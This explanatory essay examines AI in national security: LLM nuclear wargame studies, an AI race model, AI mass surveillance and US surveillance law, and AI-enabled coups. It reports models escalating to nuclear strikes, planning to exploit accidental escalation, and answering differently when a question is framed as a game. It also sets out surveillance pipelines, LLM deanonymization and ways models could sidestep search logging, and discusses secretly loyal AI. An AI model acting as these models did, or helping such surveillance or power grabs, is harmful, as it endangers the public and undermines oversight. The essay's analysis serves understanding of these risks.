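How the models handle instructions is more worrying for anyone who wants advice from them. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, although one priority was to avoid escalation. It may have been acting on the higher priority of protecting American lives. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change any model's choices, so a staff could learn very little from these models about how hawks and doves would react.

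### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models, though developers have since replaced them too. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Once a side had reached the nuclear level, the program sometimes replaced that side's action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew this was an accident.

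| Model | Wins against rivals, no deadline | Wins against rivals, with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the count seems to include every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on the scale, and two of the higher options are only threats. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

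GPT-5.2's behavior changed more between games than the other models' did. It was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals learned that they could safely take territory from it, but when there was a deadline it escalated sharply as defeat approached. It never chose full nuclear war, but it twice chose something close to it, which the game's accident rule then escalated to full nuclear war. A tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought the model was cautious.

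### How far the rules decide the result

Much of this aggression was built into the game. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A side won by gaining enough territory, and civilian deaths carried no penalty. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. Conceding was therefore nearly always a losing move, which makes it less surprising that no model did so.

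The prompts also encouraged escalation. One prompt given to the players included the sentence, "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." Several of the games with deadlines also described a threat to the state's existence, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

The rules don't explain everything, because models that faced the same rules behaved differently. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. The games are therefore better evidence that models differ than that any given model would use nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time.

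Rates are much lower when models answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. The researchers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and from Scale AI, a company that works on military decision systems. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other, in 58 percent.

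A rate per answer and a rate per game are hard to compare, because a long game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, then

chance of nuclear use in a game = 1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%

So a model that looks safe in single answers could still use nuclear weapons in almost half of such games. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, and the rules probably explain much of the remaining gap between 45 and 95 percent.

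Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for one final move in a fictional conflict where only their side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. In an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When it was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised that English rate from 40 to 93 percent. The same English prompt with an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave 37 percent.

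Touchent suggests that Japanese writing connects nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but can't inspect the training data to check. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. One of them, GPT-5.2, launched at least 93 percent of the time. It had been the most restrained player in Payne's games without deadlines, but in this scenario a strike guaranteed victory at no risk.

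Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral game with a small model from the French company Mistral. They had the model write privately about ways to de-escalate before each move, which cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and ended its nuclear strikes. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

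Their result shows that a careful user can get calmer advice, at least from that model in that game, but a hurried user may not remember to ask for it. A user who wants aggressive advice can presumably get it with a sentence too. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims, which a general would want to know first.

### From simulated play to real advice

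No government is known to have let a language model decide on war and peace, so the practical question is how a model might influence the people who do. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes software that would analyse a battlefield, propose plans, compare them through wargaming and recommend one. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency. The paper cites simulations in which frontier models play opposing national leaders as a sign that such models could become important in military planning, though others have read the same kind of simulation as a warning.

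An AI adviser can do harm without recommending a nuclear strike, by leaving concessions off a list of options. Suppose a staff asks a model for five responses to a naval blockade, and all five are forms of pressure. The minister picks the mildest and thinks it moderate. The other side's staff, using a similar tool, does the same. The crisis escalates even though people approve every step, because nobody saw the option that might have ended it. These studies didn't test whether current models would leave concessions out of such a list. Payne's models had concessions among their options and didn't use them, but the rules penalized concessions.

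Simulated play is a poor guide to the advice a minister would get, for several reasons. The games force a choice from a fixed list, while a real adviser can ask for more information or suggest waiting a day. Models may also act differently when they know they are playing a game. Touchent found that several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes but played when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. The versions that armed forces use may also have different training and instructions from the public ones.

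The models' inconsistency probably generalizes better than their aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea. That could be sensible, since states' situations differ, or it could reflect a stereotype in the training data. An officer who asks once sees a confident answer and can't tell that the next might differ. Asking several times, in different words, would reveal the inconsistency, if there is time.

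### A model of a race

Competition between states can increase danger even if every adviser is prudent. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out why in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had in mind teams competing to build the first enormously powerful AI, but the teams can be states. The model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
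2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
3. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

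Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, every team picks

s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller

More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then decides the race more than corner-cutting does.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/((n − 1)e + 1), again up to 1. Teams that know they are weak reduce safety to catch up, which forces stronger teams to reduce theirs somewhat too. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it by being less cautious.

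These formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman highlighted the surprising result that information increases the danger. In the table, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. But once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals' can reduce the danger, because a leader that sees it is far ahead can be careful without losing the race. The model therefore does not show that states should hide their progress from one another. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column.

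The model is deliberately simple. It has a single winner, leaves out negotiation and war during the race, and assumes that safety always slows development. That last assumption doesn't fit ordinary weapons well, because an army gains no advantage from a drone that attacks its own side. It fits better where failures are rare but catastrophic, because a state can skip safety tests and appear to lose nothing until a failure happens.

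### The deterrence reply and the Manhattan trap

The usual reply to calls for restraint is that a state that holds back alone risks defeat. Deterrence, as Fujimoto and Benz describe it, means convincing a possible attacker that an attack would cost more than it gained. An attacker whose forces can find targets and react much faster than the defender's may stop believing this. On this view, keeping an army slower doesn't make the world safer, because it makes war more tempting for the other side.

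The race model supports part of this. With two teams, maximum enmity, μ = 1 and no information, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one team takes every precaution while the other stays at 0.5, the risk falls only to about 44 percent, and the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. If both take every precaution, the risk disappears and each still has an even chance of winning.

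Some developers cite the race as a reason for refusing military work, but the same arithmetic suggests why a single refusal changes little. It also shows why agreements are fragile. If both teams have promised full safety, one that secretly lowers its safety level to 0.75 raises its chance of a safe victory from 50 to 54 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, cheating would no longer benefit that team.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman attack the case for racing from within, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), named after the American project that built the atomic bomb. Their argument concerns superintelligence and runs roughly as follows:

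1. The main reason for a state to race is that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. If that is true, a rival that sees itself losing faces permanent subordination, so it has a strong reason to sabotage the leader or attack before the race ends.
3. A system able to overpower another country's armed forces might also overpower its makers if they lost control of it, and racing leaves them less time to learn how to keep control.
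4. Whoever commanded such a system could also escape democratic control at home.
5. So the belief that makes winning attractive also makes racing disastrous, and states that hold it should prefer to cooperate.

The second step has a counterpart among supporters of deterrence, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this proposal, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The threat might keep states from racing, but it might also start the war it is supposed to prevent if a state mistakes an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance.

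Katzke and Futerman regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it doubts that the other will hold back. If so, reliable inspections could end the race. A supporter of racing would answer that winning alone is better than mutual restraint, in which case a state would cheat even if it trusted its rival completely. The disagreement is about how likely a race is to end in war or loss of control. The more likely that is, the less a victory is worth, and the stronger the case that the race is a trust dilemma.

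The argument is persuasive for people who accept its first step, but most military AI offers nothing close to a decisive advantage. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, yet the fighting went on for weeks. A state can race to build targeting software or autonomous drones and gain a useful edge without causing a catastrophe or achieving supremacy. The deterrence reply is stronger for these systems, but it only justifies keeping up with a rival's capabilities. It doesn't justify skipping tests or putting AI into every role, and some limits would barely weaken a state's defence.

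### Promises about nuclear command

Human control over nuclear launch is probably the best example of a limit that states can accept without giving up much. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in the first such joint statement by the United States and China.

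A state loses little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war without permission. For the same reason, the promise restrains states less than it seems to. It is a political statement without inspections, and a state can formally keep it while giving a person only six minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

The promise also doesn't settle what AI may do before the decision. The Pentagon is connecting sensors and commanders across all its forces in a programme called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which relies on AI to interpret incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the programme's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore make the final choice alone, but base it on a picture of the enemy that AI had helped to assemble. In its 2022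 Nuclear Posture Review, the US went further than in the joint statement with China and promised human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, but it didn't specify how much of the informing a machine may do.

Older restraints have meanwhile weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

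### The US–China dialogue

After President Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued the U.S. use of the term.

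Both governments have agreed to talk, and the American account also includes a means of doing so when something goes wrong. The announced measures do not limit what either side may build or deploy, or provide for inspections that would let each check the other's restraint. The race model suggests such inspections would matter most while enmity is high. The treaty talks on autonomous weapons are separate, and the United States opposed binding rules there.

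An incident channel could still be useful in a crisis. In Payne's games, 86 percent of matches included an accidental escalation, which the opponent could not tell from a deliberate one. A government whose software has done something it did not order could use the channel to say so within minutes. The other government would find it hard to decide whether to believe this, because a rival might try to exploit its own accident. Some of Payne's models planned to do so, reasoning that an opponent who thought them reckless might give way.

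## AI in government surveillance

A state can also use AI on the people it governs, even without a war or crisis. Governments have long collected more about people than their staff could read. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they call, from spying, which captures what they say. Phones and payment cards made surveillance easy years ago, but spying still needed a person to listen. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) argues that language models remove that limit because they can summarise an hour of talk or sort millions of conversations by topic.

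Older software searched for keywords, which people could avoid by choosing other words. A language model can find friends arranging to meet outside a ministry on Saturday even if none of them writes "protest". It can also search messages that the state stored years ago, before anyone took an interest in the people who wrote them.

### The price of reading everyone's messages

Suppose a state held every text message its people sent. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If 260 million adults, roughly the adult population of the United States, each write 50 messages a day of 40 tokens each, then

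260 million × 50 × 40 = 520 billion tokens a day

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, could read all of this for $52,000 a day, or about $19 million a year, at its 2025 price of $0.10 per million input tokens. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $2.6 million a day, or nearly $1 billion a year, at Anthropic's 2025 price of $5 per million. A state could spend much less by having the cheap model read everything and sending only the suspicious messages to the expensive one.

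If human readers took five seconds per message, the state would need about 2.3 million of them working eight hours a day. At $20 an hour, they would cost about $360 million a day, nearly 7,000 times as much as the cheap model.

These figures leave out the cost of storage, the model's written summaries and the staff who follow them up. They also apply only if the state already has the messages. Many apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and a cheaper model doesn't change that. But where a state already has the text, the cost of reading it is no longer high enough to protect anyone from surveillance.

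### From data to a list of names

An agency begins by collecting data or buying it from brokers, who get much of it from phone apps. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Such records usually describe a device or an account, so if a man lends his phone to his brother, the data will place him wherever his brother went.

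The agency then has to link the records that belong to one person. Older tools look for a shared identifier, such as a phone number. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used one such tool, Palantir's FALCON-SA, to connect government and commercial databases. Language models can also link accounts by what people write in them.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from what they had written online. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. In most of the other cases it gave no answer. Each attempt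 cost between $1 and $4.

About one name in ten was wrong, even though these users had never tried to hide and were probably easy to identify. A careful dissident would be harder to find. But a developer would struggle to block this kind of work because the agent's steps look like ordinary summarising and searching, which is why Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about refusals and monitoring.

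A government agency can use a model to condense thousands of a person's messages into a short profile. The model may take a joke literally, attribute a quotation to the person who shared it, or invent a detail. An official could catch these mistakes by reading the original messages, but the agency uses the model to avoid that work. Models also tend to overestimate how likely their answers are to be right. Just Security cites a study in which five models did so by 20 to 60 percent.

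The agency can then rank people, and the criterion it chooses matters more than the software. It can use a model to look for signs of a planned bombing or of disloyalty. Studies have found that models can infer political views from text that doesn't state them. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, by anonymous writers, imagines a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen, which would be more harmful if it were more accurate.

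Finally, an officer acts on the list and may question someone at the border, refuse them a visa or put their name on a watchlist, a listing they will find very hard to challenge. Automation bias makes officials likely to trust the ranking. Their incentives often encourage this too, because an analyst may lose their career for wrongly ignoring a flag but may never learn of the mistake if they act on a false one.

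### Why most threat flags would be false

Suppose that 1 adult in 100,000 is planning an attack. A model flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. In a population of 260 million adults:

true targets = 260 million ÷ 100,000 = 2,600

false flags ≈ 260 million × 0.01 = 2.6 million

At best, one flagged person in a thousand is a real target. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take about 210 officials a full year. For half the flags to be right, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 person in 100,000. A second model reading the same messages may well make the same mistakes.

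An agency can reduce false flags by acting only on the strongest matches, but it will then miss most of its targets. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match to find, their software could still find about 9 percent of those matches, and nine in ten of the matches it reported would be correct. To be that accurate, it could give a wrong answer for only about one account in a million. They tested it on 5,000 accounts that had no match, which is far too few to measure such a rare error.

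Unlike account matches, predictions of violence often can't be checked against a right answer, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out. If a flagged person never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's mind. An agency could therefore use such a system for years without learning how many of its flags were false.

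Dissidents are much less protected by this arithmetic because there are so many of them. If 30 percent of adults oppose the government, a model with the same error rates would flag 78 million people correctly and about 1.8 million wrongly, so nearly 98 percent of its flags would be right. In practice, a model would probably make more mistakes about opinions, but mass surveillance is still much better suited to finding a government's critics than the few would-be bombers.

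### What US law permits

An "any lawful use" contract allows any surveillance that is legal, and US law permits a good deal. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records, and in *Chatrie* (June 2026) it extended this to shorter periods. Agencies argue that these rulings apply when they force a company to disclose data, not when they buy it, so they would not need a warrant to buy similar records from a data broker.

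One reason to restrict government purchases of commercial data is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. Officials can fairly object that advertisers and foreign governments buy the same records, so a ban would leave only the US government without them. The House passed a bill to restrict these purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. A federal policy from the same year asks agencies to protect "sensitive" purchased data, but largely leaves each agency to decide what is sensitive. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is stricter than the law here because it mentions commercially acquired data.

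The US government also collects Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies target nearly 350,000 people a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies can store both sides of the exchange. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds.

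Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) explains in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew it through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the other spying abroad, is broader and involves no court. It allows agencies to collect communications in bulk, without naming a target. Under one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The government does not count this collection as domestic surveillance, because it is not aimed at Americans.

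How far the law limits AI surveillance depends largely on whether it restricts collecting data or analysing it. In Laperruque's reading, the government counts only collection as "surveillance". Astral Codex Ten claims almost the reverse, that officials call building the database "gathering" and use "collecting" and "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching it. The accounts can't both be right if the government uses these terms consistently, but under either one, a ban on one activity could leave the other unrestricted.

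Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts a case in which a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching a Section 702 database raises its own Fourth Amendment question. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, but she let prosecutors use the evidence.

### How models get around search rules

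The rules for Section 702 data assume that an analyst who wants an American's messages will type in a name, phone number or email address. The system records the search, and an auditor can check it later. But an analyst might ask an AI model to identify a protest's organisers. The model could produce an American's messages without anyone typing that person's name, so the search might never count as one about an American.

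A dispute over simpler software suggests this worry is realistic. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* cites press reports that the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to narrow broad searches to particular people, including Americans, without logging the filtering as a search. The ruling is secret.

Models weaken other rules too. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to request it. A model might work out the name from the surrounding details, much as the agent did with Hacker News users. Agencies also have to delete most unreviewed data about Americans after five years, unless a senior official certifies in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of these certifications, leaving the official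 to sign them without checking each one.

Just Security describes these as risks, and outsiders don't know whether agencies use models in these ways. Agencies could also program a model to log every American whose messages it opens, which might give auditors a better record than they have now, but Congress has not required this.

### The government's reply

The government says that existing law and oversight are enough. In the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief argued that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, and officials denied planning to conduct it. A June 2026 presidential memorandum requires national security agencies to use AI in ways consistent with civil liberties and privacy law.

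FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's Section 702 searches complied with the rules more than 99 percent of the time and that it audited them continuously. That would be a great improvement over the more than 278,000 improper searches reported in a 2022 court opinion that Locke Step cites. Those included searches on people arrested at protests and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. But Patel's figure can cover only the searches that the FBI logs.

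Officials also argue that requiring a warrant for each search would endanger national security. The government attributes more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing at least partly to Section 702, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress that it would be a mistake to demand a second approval for information the government already holds. A warrant requirement would have a real drawback, because an investigator with a vague lead often can't meet the standard for a warrant. But the 60 percent figure covers the whole programme, which even most critics want to keep, and doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from searching for Americans.

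The assurances about intentions are harder to rely on, because intentions change with governments. The June memorandum replaced a more detailed framework from the Biden administration and did not specify how agencies should protect civil liberties. The military has also spied on domestic critics before. During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A similar programme today would need far fewer people, so fewer could object or leak.

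### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

US immigration enforcement provides some of the clearest evidence that a government uses language models on information about individuals. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI uses in 2025 lists a Palantir service that uses a language model to summarise tips ICE receives from the public. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows officers possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable their address is. These tools correspond closely to the summarising and ranking steps, but their existence and purpose are not evidence of how often they are wrong.

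404 Media reported that Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app that immigration officers carry, gave two different wrong names for the same detained woman. Representative Bennie Thompson alleged that ICE officials had told Congress an officer could trust a match over a birth certificate. If so, a false match could lead officers to detain a citizen who was carrying proof of citizenship.

The government has also pursued people for their opinions. In March 2025, State Department officials told reporters that they would use AI to review student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas. That September, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. It is unclear how much AI contributed. An ICE official testified that a team of analysts went through about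 5,000 names, mostly from a private website, and wrote 100 to 200 reports. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, an AI agent could have researched all 5,000 people for at most $20,000.

The evidence from China shows intentions more clearly than results. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned an account, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI did not establish that anyone built the system. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of about 133,000 texts, apparently meant for a language model that would flag politically sensitive writing, including complaints about corrupt police. The leak shows that someone was developing such a tool, but not who ran it or what happened to the people who wrote the texts.

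*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites China's Social Credit System as an example of AI mass surveillance, but much of that system consists of business records and blacklists of people who ignored court orders. A Chinese developer would have less room to refuse surveillance work than Anthropic had, because Chinese law requires companies to support state objectives, according to CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*.

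The best measurement of AI's effect on protest also comes from China. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition technology with records of unrest. Governments bought more of it after protests. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets then led to less unrest in places that had bought more. This is fairly good evidence that the technology helped to suppress protest, though police who buy cameras may also become stricter in other ways. No comparable study of language models seems to exist yet.

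In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law so that police could ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Those identified risked fines of up to about €500. The Budapest march still went ahead in June, and the threat of facial recognition did not keep people at home. Organisers estimated the crowd at up to 200,000, far more than in earlier years. In July the police announced that they would not take action against those who had attended. The size of the crowd probably helped to protect them, since fining so many people would have been politically damaging even if the cameras had identified every one.

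## AI as a means of seizing or keeping power

Hungary's police could legally have fined people who joined the Budapest march, but decided not to. Rulers need soldiers to man roadblocks, clerks to process arrests and engineers to keep the television station on air, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. If AI could do their work competently and obeyed every order, a ruler would no longer depend on them.

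This matters most in a coup, when a small group seizes power illegally, usually by force or the threat of it. It also matters in a self-coup, when a sitting leader uses their office to escape legal limits.

### When soldiers refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which can end martial law by majority vote. Many of the soldiers moved slowly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. Within about three hours, 190 members had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly partly because soldiers and police were reluctant to act.

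Nobody seems to have a good count of how often refusals like this stop coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. But their count does not separate coups that failed because of refusals from those that failed because of bad planning or because loyal troops fought back.

The evidence on crackdowns is better. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, examined 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded that a dictator go and the police could not contain them, so that he needed the army. They recorded a "loyalty shift" when the army declined to use large-scale force, whether it stayed in barracks or openly backed the protesters. Their case list gives these totals:

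| Army's response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 with data |

The army declined to rescue the ruler in 21 of the 40 crises. Armies probably refused less often than that overall, because the 40 crises leave out movements that a dictator crushed early. In a 2008 article based on an earlier version of the same data, Stephan and Chenoweth called the absence of such campaigns their study's main limitation. The table also can't prove that refusals bring rulers down, since generals may abandon a ruler because they can see he is about to fall.

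Of the 19 rulers whose armies obeyed and fired on the crowds, 12 still lost office within a year, most often because their own allies turned on them. In Poland in 1970, the army and police put down a shipyard workers' revolt, and the Politburo then pushed out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. A ruler with perfectly obedient machines could still be removed by his colleagues, unless he could also rule without them.

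Researchers disagree about what makes soldiers defect. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, argued that peaceful campaigns had been more than twice as effective as violent ones, partly because they win over members of the armed forces. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found misreported results and conclusions that changed under small, reasonable changes to the statistics. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and defended their conclusion in an August working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects*. The dispute is about whether peaceful protest works better than violence, and it doesn't settle how much a ruler needs the army.

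*Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) may explain some of the confusion. It finds that peaceful campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent conflicts. Many of the soldiers in Seoul did something like shirking, which is much safer for a soldier than mutiny and hard for a commander to prove. Software has no family in the crowd and no reason to shirk, so automation could remove this kind of resistance without anyone noticing.

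Rulers have tried to reduce their dependence on soldiers before, for example by splitting the security forces into specialised units. In a study summarised by Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country fell from 76 to 14 percent when specialisation rose from minimal to moderate. But Dahl (2016) found in *Military Defection* that defection was more likely where rulers had used a broad set of measures against coups. Both results could be true, because giving each force its own job may cause less resentment than setting rival forces to watch each other.

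Automation would appeal to a dictator for the same reason as those earlier methods. According to Croissant and colleagues, coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, while peaceful mass protests removed only 7 percent. A dictator's own officers are a greater danger to him than protesters are, and automation could let him replace some of those officers too.

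### What changes when machines do the work

Suppose a plot needs ten army units, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If copies of one model run all ten units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the plot's chance of success rises to about 90 percent. Human units aren't really independent, since officers watch what others do before committing. But a plotter still has to persuade many people, any of whom could reveal the plot. When every unit runs the same model, one decision about its training determines whether the plot gets all ten units or none.

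*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. It mainly concerns systems much more capable than today's, which could replace most of the people a government relies on. Plotters might not need to automate a whole army, because coups have often succeeded with small forces that took a few important sites and convinced everyone else that resistance was pointless.

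No army in 2026 could hold a capital with machines alone. Language models mostly do desk work, and people still fire the weapons even when an army uses a system like Maven. Officials who compile lists or draft orders could therefore lose their ability to obstruct a ruler well before soldiers do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus on three routes to power: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the strongest models.

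### Openly loyal systems

A head of state or defence minister could have AI systems built to obey him, and he might not have to hide it. Armies are supposed to follow their commander, so "obey the chain of command" sounds like a sensible instruction for a military model. This instruction becomes dangerous if the model obeys even illegal orders and does work that people could previously have refused to do. Both changes could happen gradually, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed.

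Analysts have legitimate uses for models that seldom refuse, so the Pentagon's wish for such models is not evidence of a plan to seize or keep power. But a model that never refuses an analyst's lawful request may also comply when a president asks for something unlawful. Even if refusals are removed for good reasons, they will also be gone for a later leader who wants to misuse the model.

Of the ways to seize or keep power with AI, replacing people who might refuse unlawful orders leaves the most evidence. Engineers write the model's instructions, testers see how it responds to an unlawful order, and contracts record who can change it. Legislators could ask for this evidence, although very few people would know what to ask about if the model ran on a classified network. The clearest warning would be a ministry that replaced people in sensitive posts with AI and refused to say whether the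 AI could decline an illegal order.

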